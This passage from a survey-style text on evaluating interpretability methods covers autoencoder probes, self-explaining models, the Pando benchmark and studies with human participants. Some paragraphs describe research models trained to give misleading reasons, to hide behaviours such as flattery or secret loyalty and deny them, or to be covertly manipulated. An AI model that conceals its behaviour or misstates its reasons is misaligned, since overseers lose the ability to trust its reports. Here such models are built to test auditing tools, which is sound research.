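In the conjunction example, narrowing the ten features to the two that mattered reduced the number of examples the student needed. A sparse autoencoder might similarly reduce the number of labels a probe needs. It rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of thousands or even millions, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. If one feature already stands for "mentions a living room", a probe should need only a few labelled sentences to find it.

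Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an address is in Manhattan. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. For each task, they converted the activations at the last token of each text into autoencoder features and picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" training examples. They trained a linear classifier on those features.

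The researchers compared two toolkits. One contained five standard methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, a version of it on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The other added the autoencoder probes to these five. For each task, the researchers picked the method in each toolkit that did best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. The difference between the two toolkits' test scores is the learning gain from having the autoencoders. This design avoids the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test.

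The researchers repeated the comparison with 20 training set sizes, from 2 examples to 1,024. The autoencoders didn't meaningfully improve average results at any size. They also didn't help when one answer was much rarer than the other or when some training labels were wrong. In the tests with few examples or unbalanced answers, the researchers' rule picked an autoencoder probe on as many as 40 of the datasets, so these probes often did best on the validation data without doing better on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, the rule picked them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the toolkit that included them did slightly worse.

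The autoencoder probes did win on some individual tasks, which an average can hide. But a researcher with a new task doesn't know in advance whether the probes will win on it, and validation data didn't predict this reliably enough.

The features' readable descriptions sometimes helped improve a probe. One probe learned to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and did poorly after the researchers changed the language. Its eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials in scientific experiments. When the researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and kept only the top one, the probe's score rose by 0.024 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The readable features also helped the researchers find mislabelled data and misleading patterns, but simpler methods without autoencoders found them too.

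Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if autoencoders improve our understanding of models, they should improve performance on some task that is hard to fake. This seems reasonable as a long-run test, but results from one kind of learner aren't enough. A probe gains nothing from readable features if it can already find the property in the raw activations, while a person may find 16 described features much easier to follow than thousands of unlabelled weights.

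Some researchers have reported better results from autoencoder probes that combine features from the whole text instead of using only the last token's. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that such results needn't contradict the 113-task study, because the experiments differ in how they combine tokens, which features they select and which baselines they use. When Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary baseline probes combine tokens too, much of the autoencoders' apparent advantage disappeared.

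Newer autoencoders haven't changed the results much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats earlier autoencoders on another set of probing tasks, but is only marginally better than them on the 113 tasks. On the same tasks, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 76.5% from a single feature and 81.0% from five, using one autoencoder for the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

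Scores like these need a random baseline too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions that keep part of the network frozen at random values. With five-feature probes, the frozen versions scored only 3% to 8% lower. A probe's success may therefore come more from having thousands of features to choose from than from training the autoencoder to find meaningful ones.

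Researchers also disagree about how to summarise results across different numbers of labels. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests autoencoders with between 1 and 256 labelled documents per class and averages the accuracy with equal weight on every doubling, so going from 1 document to 2 counts as much as going from 128 to 256. A description length gives every label equal weight, so the second half of a large dataset can outweigh the first few examples, where autoencoders were supposed to help.

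Autoencoders may still have other uses. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can beat simple baselines at steering (changing a model's output by altering its activations). A student that is a language-model agent reading an autoencoder's output could also benefit in different ways than a probe does.

### Models that describe their own features

Each feature still needs a description, and a large autoencoder has too many features for people to label by hand. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted a feature's vector into the prompt of a second model, the explainer, as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to produce a description such as "city names". The training descriptions came from a public database of automatically labelled features. In the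 main experiment, the explainer was also a copy of Llama-3.1-8B.

For comparison, a nearest-neighbour method found the most similar feature in the training set and repeated its description. Another language model graded all the descriptions by how similar they were to those in the database. After training on 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the data, the Llama explainer reached 92.9% of the score that nearest neighbours achieved with all the data. Qwen3-8B, a similarly sized model from another company, learned much more slowly. With the same 0.8%, it reached 35% of its own final score, while Llama reached 71% of its own.

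Li and colleagues describe self-explaining as about a hundred times more sample-efficient than nearest neighbours. The advantage may be smaller if both methods have to reach the same score, since they report that nearest neighbours with 32,000 features per layer did about as well as Llama with 1,000, a ratio of about 32. Nearest neighbours is also a weak baseline, because it can only repeat descriptions in its training data.

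They attribute Llama's advantage to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than other models can. The table compares explainers after training on the full dataset. Another language model, the simulator, read each description and predicted how strongly the feature would respond to various texts. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real responses, multiplied by 100. The last column repeats the test with whole activations, which the explainers had not trained on.

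| Explainer | Autoencoder features | Whole activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explaining itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained connection | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, connection trained in advance | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Nearest neighbours, all layers | 33.7 | 38.9 |

Llama-3-8B, a separate model, explained Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. So an explainer can have the advantage without being the model it explains, as long as the two represent things in much the same way, as closely related models do.

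The two rows for the 70-billion-parameter Llama also suggest that shared representations matter. Its vectors have a different length, so it needs a connecting layer to translate the smaller model's vectors into its own format. When that layer started untrained, the model had to learn the translation and the descriptions at the same time. When Li and colleagues first trained the layer to match the two models' activations on ordinary text, without any descriptions, the score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. Qwen also started with an untrained connecting layer, which may explain much of its slow start. A fairer comparison of sample efficiency would give every explainer a trained connecting layer before counting the labelled features it needs.

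The larger Llama trailed on whole activations even with the trained connection. A simple linear translation may lose too much information, or there may be some further benefit to having a model explain itself. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Another experiment tested whether explainers could predict the effect of changing the target model's internals. The researchers gave the target model a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. Qwen exactly predicted its own results 64.0% of the time, while Llama exactly predicted Qwen's 54.1% of the time. Llama predicted its own 48.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's 41.7% of the time.

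When the researchers withheld the replacement activations from the explainers, Qwen still predicted itself 59.9% of the time and Llama 45.2%. Each predicted itself better than the other model predicted it with the activations. At least half of each model's advantage didn't depend on reading the activations. A copy of Qwen presumably has the same knowledge as Qwen and makes the same mistakes, so it can often predict Qwen's answer by working out its own.

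A more capable outside model can overcome this advantage. In the last experiment, the explainers predicted how a model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if the researchers removed a hint such as "Hint: A". Llama Instruct exactly predicted its own results 18.2% of the time, while Qwen exactly predicted Llama's 33.1% of the time. Llama still had some advantage on itself, since it predicted its own results better than Qwen's.

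Explainers like these pass part of the test of predicting what happens after a change, which most of the probes in this section never face. They may still succeed mostly because they resemble the target, which they could do without explaining how it works. A person can read their output, unlike the gradients and number sequences that sped up other students. A description such as "city names" could help someone predict when a feature will respond, but the scores for these descriptions came from language models, not from people making such predictions.

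## Tests on models whose true rule is known

Nobody knows for certain what a feature inside Llama stands for, so researchers can only compare an explainer's descriptions with other descriptions. Similarly, in most of the experiments so far, nobody knew the teacher's rule well enough to check the student's reasons against it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to follow a rule they chose. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

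A planted rule also makes it hard for students to match a teacher just by being good at its task, as they often did in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. If a teacher recommends cars according to a randomly drawn rule, knowing about cars is little help in predicting its recommendations.

### How Pando works

*Pando* contains 720 language models, each fine-tuned on its own random decision tree. Each input has ten fields describing a car, a film or a request to an AI system. Five fields have two possible values, such as leather or cloth seats, and five are numbers, such as the price. The teacher answers yes or no. A tree of depth 1 tests one field, for example by recommending every car from 2010 or earlier. A tree of depth 4 tests four fields before each answer and has 16 leaves, or end points, each marked yes or no.

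All the teachers are versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The researchers trained each on 100,000 examples and kept only those that followed their tree on more than 95% of new inputs. They divided the teachers equally among three conditions:

- With no explanation, the teacher learned only to answer yes or no. When asked for a reason, it usually gives none or makes one up.
- In the faithful condition, it also learned to give the real reason for each answer.
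- In the misleading condition, it learned to answer correctly but to give a reason from a second tree, which uses entirely different fields.

In these conditions, the researchers control what a model outputs when asked for its rule, to address what they call the elicitation confounder. If asking is enough to get the rule, a tool for inspecting the model's internals can appear to uncover it without adding anything.

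The student is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 receives ten random inputs with the teacher's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool on those inputs, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 new inputs. It gets no tool output for them, which prevents leakage.

Earlier experiments also used some of these tools, such as gradients and sparse autoencoders. Relevance patching (RelP) works backwards through the network, as a gradient calculation does, but with modified rules for passing importance from layer to layer. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of the network into words. Circuit tracing links features like an autoencoder's into a graph from the input to the answer. The researchers ask the teacher for its reasons by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue for ten tokens.

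### A bound on what a tool can add

*Pando* also gives a mathematical limit on how much a tool can help. Let X be a new input and Y the teacher's answer to it. The student already has the ten cases, D, and the teacher's own explanation, V. If W is the tool's output, then

best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I is the conditional mutual information, measured in nats. It is the amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. The proof takes four steps:

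1. The best possible student always picks the likelier answer. If p is the probability of a yes given what it has, its accuracy is ½ plus the average distance between p and ½.
2. Adding W changes p to some new value q, so accuracy can rise by at most the average of |q − p|.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits |q − p| to the square root of half the KL divergence between the two predictions.
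4. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and the average KL divergence is I.

For the best possible student to gain 4.7 points, the tool has to supply at least 0.0044 nats per answer (about 0.006 bits), which is very little. The bound allows a gain of 10 points at 0.02 nats and 59 points at 0.69 nats, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry, although no tool could add more than 50. The bound is therefore most useful when the tool supplies no information (I = 0). This is the case when the teacher has already stated its whole rule, and no tool can then improve on the best use of that statement.

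Real students don't make the best use of the information they have. A tool that adds no information can still help a student by drawing attention to a pattern the student missed in the ten cases, and the bound doesn't rule this out.

### Accuracy on new cases

The table shows the student's simulation accuracy, averaged over the four depths. Tree voting is a simple program that uses only the ten cases. It generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict any of the cases, and lets the rest vote.

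| What the student receives with the ten cases | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The teacher's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
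| Nothing (tree voting instead of language models) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When teachers had not been trained to explain themselves, adding RelP to the cases raised the student's score by 4.7 points. Adding autoencoders, the logit lens or circuit tracing instead lowered the score slightly, by no more than 2 points.

When the teacher was faithful, asking added 8.8 points, more than any tool, but the student still got almost a fifth of the new cases wrong. Each stated reason covers only the path that one input took through the tree, and ten tokens are probably too few for a reason with three or four conditions. When the teacher was misleading, asking made the student slightly worse.

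Some models can report a planted rule without being trained to. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to give particular weights to the attributes of things like flats, then asked it how much weight it gave each one. Its reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it was using, so they were informative but far from exact. Training it on accurate explanations improved its reports.

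RelP's lead looks smaller next to tree voting, which had no access to the teacher's internals but came within 2.6 points of RelP in the first condition and within 0.2 in the misleading one. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the voting program has the rule's form (a tree of depth 1 to 4) built in and the language models don't. But it shows that the ten cases contain more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, so part of RelP's gain may come from helping the student use the cases better.

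The researchers repeated the test with 3, 5, 20 and 50 cases, and the ranking of the tools stayed much the same. RelP's lead over the cases alone was about 10 points with 3 cases and narrowed as the number of cases grew. This matches the earlier experiments with highlighted words, where explanations helped most when students had few examples.

### Right answers and right fields

Because the researchers know each tree, they can also check which fields appear in the student's written rule. They score this by F1, which combines precision (the share of the named fields that matter) with recall (the share of the fields that matter that the student named). These are the results for teachers with no explanation:

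| Depth of tree | Accuracy, cases alone | Accuracy, with RelP | Field F1, cases alone | Field F1, with RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |
| Average | 75.0% | 79.7% | 61.6% | 78.4% |

On average, accuracy rises by 4.7 points and F1 by 16.8. At depth 4, accuracy rises by only 3.6 points, while F1 rises by 22.7. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that RelP reveals almost nothing about the most complicated rules.

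Accuracy lags because knowing which fields a deep tree uses is only a small part of knowing the tree. In the conjunction example, naming the two relevant features left four candidate rules. A tree of depth 4 has 15 tests, each with its own threshold or value, and 16 leaves. If a case is equally likely to reach any leaf, ten random cases reach fewer than eight leaves on average. A student that knew every test would still have to guess the answers at the other leaves, and would score only about 74% if the leaves' answers were unrelated.

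At depth 4 with RelP, the student named only 46% of the fields that mattered, though 81% of the fields it named were right. With the cases alone, 50% of the fields it named were right, not much better than the 40% or less expected from random picking.

A student can also predict well for partly wrong reasons. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ran the student with RelP five times on one car-buying teacher. The true rule used fuel economy, the interior and horsepower. One run scored 87% with a rule based on the interior, price and fuel economy. Price had no effect on the teacher, and horsepower was missing. Two other runs used only the interior and price, and scored 76% and 77%. In all three runs, the student learned to say yes to cloth seats if the price was below about $80,000. Prices ran from $5,000 to $100,000, so the false condition excluded only about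 a fifth of cars with cloth seats, which limited the loss of accuracy. The remaining two runs scored 47% and 57%.

Misleading explanations also harm the student's reasons more than its answers. Asking a misleading teacher lowered accuracy by 1.9 points and field F1 by 8.0. The student named fields from the false explanation more often than expected by chance.

Field F1 also has a limitation. A rule that recommends expensive cars and one that recommends cheap cars get the same F1 because both name the price, even though they give opposite answers. The two scores together are more informative than either alone.

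### Tracking the decision or the task

The researchers also examined the tools' raw output without a student. For 80 car-buying teachers, they converted each tool's output into an importance score for each of the five fields with two possible values. They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores came from which field was scored, how much more came from the field's value, and how much more came from whether the teacher's rule used that field.

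| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, favouring rare ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

RelP's scores mostly reflect which fields affect the teacher's answer. The logit lens scores depend more on the task, because some fields score highly in every teacher whether or not they affect the answer. Autoencoder features have a similar problem. A list of active features might include "car brands and models" and "describing condition", but these respond to any description of a car, so they give the student little information about the teacher's rule. Among rare features, a car's condition was mentioned an average of 123 times when it was in the rule and 110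 times when it wasn't, while colour wasn't mentioned in either case.

The researchers repeated the analysis on all ten fields, measuring how well each field's score separates the teachers that use that field from those that don't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, RelP averaged 0.90 and gradients 0.85. The logit lens and the autoencoder methods scored about 0.5.

These figures make RelP look easier to use than it is. Each one compares the same field across many teachers, but a student sees only one teacher and has to compare different fields. Price averaged a RelP score of 7.3 when it had no effect, nearly as high as the 7.7 that the number of seats averaged when it did. For one teacher whose rule depended only on a car's condition, RelP gave a used car 7.9 for condition and 6.8 for price, so a student could reasonably conclude that both mattered.

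### The student's skill

A tool's score in *Pando* depends on how well GPT-5.1 uses its output. To find out how much better a student could do, the researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spend about 25 hours trying 78 versions of the procedure. The best version raised accuracy on the car-buying teachers from 80.7% with RelP to 82.7%, and field F1 from 80.1% to 85.0%. Accuracy on the other two topics rose by 1.4 points. Most of the later improvements changed how the student used the information it already had. For example, one change was an instruction to start with a simple rule and check it against all ten cases. The agent also tried autoencoders, attention weights and probes as new sources of information, but none helped.

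There was probably more room for improvement on the deeper trees. Wang and colleagues calculated the accuracy of the best single-field rule for a sample of 80 car-buying teachers. It averaged 80.3% at depth 3 and 70.5% at depth 4, about 10 points above the students with RelP at both depths. Finding that rule requires all 100 answers, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that the students were missing simple approximations as well as complicated rules. The same calculation shows that depth overstates the difficulty of some trees. Because the leaves are random, both sides of a test can give the same answer, which makes the test irrelevant. Half of the sampled trees of depth 2 reduced to a single field.

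A weak student can also stop improving long before additional cases stop being informative. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave GPT-4o between 2 and 100 observations of a hidden program, formal language or equation. Its score levelled off at about 10 observations. Bayesian methods designed for each kind of problem kept improving, so the later observations still contained useful information. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may level off later.

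GPT-4o did better when it chose its own queries after the first ten observations, and it kept improving over up to 50 rounds. Some of this benefit came from testing its own ideas, because when Geng and colleagues gave the same queries and answers to another copy of GPT-4o, it did worse than the copy that had chosen them. *Pando* fixes the ten queries in advance, so every student gets the same evidence but can't look for a case that would separate two candidate rules. A tool might help less if students could choose their own cases, or more if it suggested which ones to try.

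### Whether planted rules resemble learned ones

Results on planted rules also depend on how the researchers planted them. Training a model to answer only yes or no can damage its other abilities. Wang and colleagues found that the *Pando* teachers with no explanation had lost about 14% of their score on a test of chat quality. Their reasoning on math problems also differed enough from the original Gemma's that a judge could tell the two apart about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even if such a teacher has some access to its rule, it may fail to explain it because training has damaged its ability to write explanations.

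*Pando* retrained 80 of these teachers on the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer to each input. The retrained teachers kept more of their general abilities. The logit lens tended to improve most on the teachers whose abilities recovered most, while most other tools showed no reliable pattern like this. The logit lens's poor result may therefore be partly due to how *Pando* trained its models.

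Wang and colleagues also found that, among the original teachers, students recovered the rules of the more capable ones more accurately, but this pattern disappeared after adjusting for the complexity of the rule. Simpler rules were easier to find and also did less damage to the teacher during training. The pattern held equally for students that saw only the ten cases, whose evidence a teacher's general ability couldn't affect. A student without the tool therefore serves as a baseline and can also expose an effect that has nothing to do with interpretability.

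The training method matters for other planted behaviours too. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four interpretability tools still did much better on some of these models than on others, and no training method consistently produced the easiest ones. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards.

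Szablewski and colleagues also distilled planted behaviours into other models, always from a different family to avoid subliminal learning. The behaviours were generally much harder for the tools to reveal in the distilled models, even though they were about as strong as before. A tool that does well on one set of planted rules may therefore do badly on rules that a model learned in another way.

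*Pando* has a narrow range. Its rules are short and use fields named in the input, and all its teachers share one small base model. The researchers argue that failure under such favourable conditions is a bad sign for harder problems. The results on training methods weaken this argument somewhat, since a rule added by brief fine-tuning may be stored differently from one learned over a model's whole training. RelP's success has the same limitation.

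### Benchmarks with other known answers

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used larger models and more realistic secrets in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it. The student, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% when another language model generated varied texts for the target to complete. Tools that used the target's internals helped on some of the easier models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that used only its outputs.

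Some tools produced good evidence, but the student didn't use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and attribute it to students using the tool too little, failing to separate useful output from noise, or seeing the evidence without reaching the right hypothesis. *Pando* objects that *AuditBench* doesn't limit the number of questions, so a student may learn the secret by asking enough of them, and the benchmark can't show how much the internals help when the number of cases is fixed.

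*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does vary the number of queries. It tests how well a probe can detect whether someone has manipulated a network in a way designed to keep its outputs plausible. With only the network's yes-or-no outputs, the probe scored about 0.50, or chance, however many queries it had. Access to the number behind each output raised the score by 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped most when the probe had access to more of the internals, but going beyond about 100 helped little. Here more examples of the output can't replace access to internals, whereas in *Pando* more cases gradually made up for the lack of a tool.

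Other benchmarks grade the explanation without asking anyone to predict behaviour. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) provides 84 small networks based on known programs, so the role of each of 163 components is known. A language-model agent receives the relevant circuit and must describe what each part does. This is a stricter test than asking for field names, because an agent could name every field correctly without knowing how the network combines them.

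Researchers can also test which of two known rules a model has learned when its training data fit both. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), networks learned to classify strings of brackets from data consistent with both a counting rule (as many opening as closing brackets) and a nesting rule (every bracket properly paired). Strings such as ")(", which satisfy only the counting rule, show which rule a network has learned. The researchers tried to predict this using only the networks' internals on strings like those in the training data. They treated patterns in the internals as signs of a rule, without assuming that the patterns caused the output. A student could learn to predict from these patterns how a network will behave on strings unlike any in its training data, without knowing how the network applies the rule.

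## Studies with people as the students

In *Pando*, GPT-5.1 did a job that an interpretability researcher would otherwise do. Researchers use machine students because these are cheap to train and test, but the researchers usually want explanations that people can use. A machine student's score is therefore most useful if it predicts how much the same explanation would help a person.

### Highlighted film reviews

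Pruthi and colleagues tested this in a small study with 30 crowdworkers. Each worker read 40 film reviews with the sentiment classifier's labels and some words highlighted, then predicted its labels for 20 new reviews without highlights. One group saw highlights from attention, another from LIME, and a control group saw random highlights. The researchers chose reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so workers could not do well just by judging each review's sentiment correctly.

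Workers scored 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights. Attention had ranked first with machine students, but here it did no better than random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.14 for attention against random highlights).

The trial was too small to detect an advantage like the one found with networks as students. With about 10 workers per group and 20 predictions each, two groups would have to differ by roughly 9 points to be significantly different, even if every prediction were independent. Attention highlights had raised the BERT-base student's accuracy by 2.4 points after 1,000 reviews. The researchers would have needed nearly 300 workers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

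The trial also had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether any of the highlights helped. All three groups scored above 50%, so they matched at least some of the classifier's mistakes. They may have learned to do this from the 40 reviews, or they may have misread the same ambiguous reviews as the classifier did.

### Predictions before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared people's predictions before and after they saw explanations. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions. One model classified sentences from film reviews, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

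The study had two kinds of test. In the new-case test, participants studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the edited-case test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted its output on an edited version of the case, once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original case. The researchers balanced the cases so that participants couldn't do well by giving the true label or by assuming that edits never mattered.

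Participants saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gave the estimated weights of five features.
- Anchor gave a condition, such as the presence of a word, under which the model would very probably make the same prediction.
- Prototype showed the most similar case from a small stored set.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of edits that would change the prediction.
- Composite combined the other four.

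The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns contain the same predictions as the first two, regrouped by test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | New cases | Edited cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
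| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

The only statistically significant gains were LIME's on census records and Prototype's on edited cases. The evidence for them is fairly weak, because in 20 comparisons about one would pass the usual threshold by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were between 8 and 13 points, so the other explanations may also have had effects that the study couldn't detect. Prototype is also hard to compare with LIME because it is a separate network, so participants who saw its explanations were predicting a different model.

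*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) objects that participants always took the test without explanations first and then repeated it with the same cases. Some of the improvement could come from practice. The new-case tests show little sign of this, since the average change was close to zero. But on edited cases, accuracy rose with all five explanations, by an average of 6 points. Either practice or having the explanation in view while answering could produce that pattern. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have separated the two effects.

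Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated highly, so ratings are a poor substitute for testing people. For film reviews, they estimated that one extra rating point went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. Composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve people's predictions.

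In one of the failures, the model gave a positive verdict on "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", and participants had to predict its verdict after an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's explanation was that the model would probably give a positive verdict as long as "bittersweet" was present. That may have been true, but it didn't help participants predict the verdict without that word. Only 7 of 13 participants, across all the methods, correctly predicted that the verdict would become negative.

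### Where to look and what to look for

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 1,150 people recruited online, and gave each person only one kind of explanation. Participants studied five photographs with a classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new photographs without explanations. They did this three times, studying 15 photographs in total. They could look back at the examples during the test, so they had less to remember.

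The researchers used three tasks. In one, the classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily distinguish by shape. The third used a standard image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the examples, so participants couldn't succeed by naming the right animal.

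The explanations were heatmaps of the important parts of each photograph. Colin and colleagues calculated a score by dividing the accuracy of people trained with heatmaps by the accuracy of people trained without them. A score of 1.10 means the people trained with heatmaps were 10% more accurate, in relative terms. The control heatmaps came from a program that picks out eye-catching parts of a photograph without using the classifier.

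| Heatmap seen in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
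| Grad-CAM (coarse map from a late layer) | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Heatmaps helped people on both the husky and leaf tasks. People who saw saliency maps predicted the leaf classifier's outputs with 83.2% accuracy after five examples, while people without maps reached only 78.6% after 15. The maps therefore cut the number of examples needed by at least two-thirds, a larger reduction than for many of the machine students. The best method depended on the task. Saliency did well on leaves but was one of the two weakest methods on huskies, where Grad-CAM came first. Only SmoothGrad was significantly better than no explanation on both tasks.

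No method helped with foxes. To test whether unfaithful heatmaps were to blame, Colin and colleagues removed the most highlighted pixels and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. The heatmaps for foxes were no less faithful by this measure than the others. Across all the methods, the more faithful heatmaps were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Complexity didn't explain the failure either.

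Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. If the highlighted area is snow, a person can guess the whole rule. If it is a fox's ear, the person still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to the ear's length, its width or the shape of its tip. This fits the finding that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The idea is plausible, but with only three tasks, anything else that made the foxes unusual would produce a similar correlation. A better test would vary how similar the two classes look while keeping the rest of the task the same.

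### Changing the model's answer

Pruthi and colleagues suggested that people might learn more if they could try their own inputs on the model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 173 crowdworkers and a BERT model that distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only slightly better than chance at this task, so the crowdworkers had few beliefs of their own to confuse with the model's.

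Each session lasted 90 minutes. For each review, participants guessed the model's verdict, then had three minutes to edit the text so that the verdict changed, watching the model's confidence change as they edited. They weren't allowed to change the experience described in the review. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but not add that the staff were unfriendly. They saw explanations for 20 training reviews and none for 10 test reviews. Counting their edits, participants saw the model's output on about 225 different texts.

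Some groups saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. For two others, Arora and colleagues trained a machine student, a linear model that gives every word a fixed weight. They trained it on the labels BERT gave to about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it matched BERT on 88.2% of them. Both groups saw words highlighted according to the linear model's weights, and one also saw a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each label.

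| Explanation | Correct guesses | Test verdicts changed by editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Linear student's highlights | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Linear student's highlights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. But people who had seen the word list changed two and a half times as many verdicts as people who had seen no explanations, even though the list was no longer on the screen. About a fifth of their edits used words from the list.

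These participants did well on one test of understanding, changing an input to get a different output, but did not improve on another, predicting the model's output in new cases. Arora and colleagues suggest that a person can learn a few words that push the model towards "fake" without learning how the model weighs everything in a review. The guessing score may also have hidden some progress, because it averages all 30 guesses, including those made before participants had seen many explanations.

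A machine student can also help a person indirectly, as the word list shows. The linear model was trained on far more of BERT's predictions than a person could study, and Arora and colleagues condensed what it had learned into a list of 40 words. This only works if the linear model is simple, and even then a person can't take in all of it. In a separate test, participants correctly guessed a linear model's predictions 54.5% of the time when its weights were shown during training, compared with 53.1% when they weren't.

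### Simulating a study before running it

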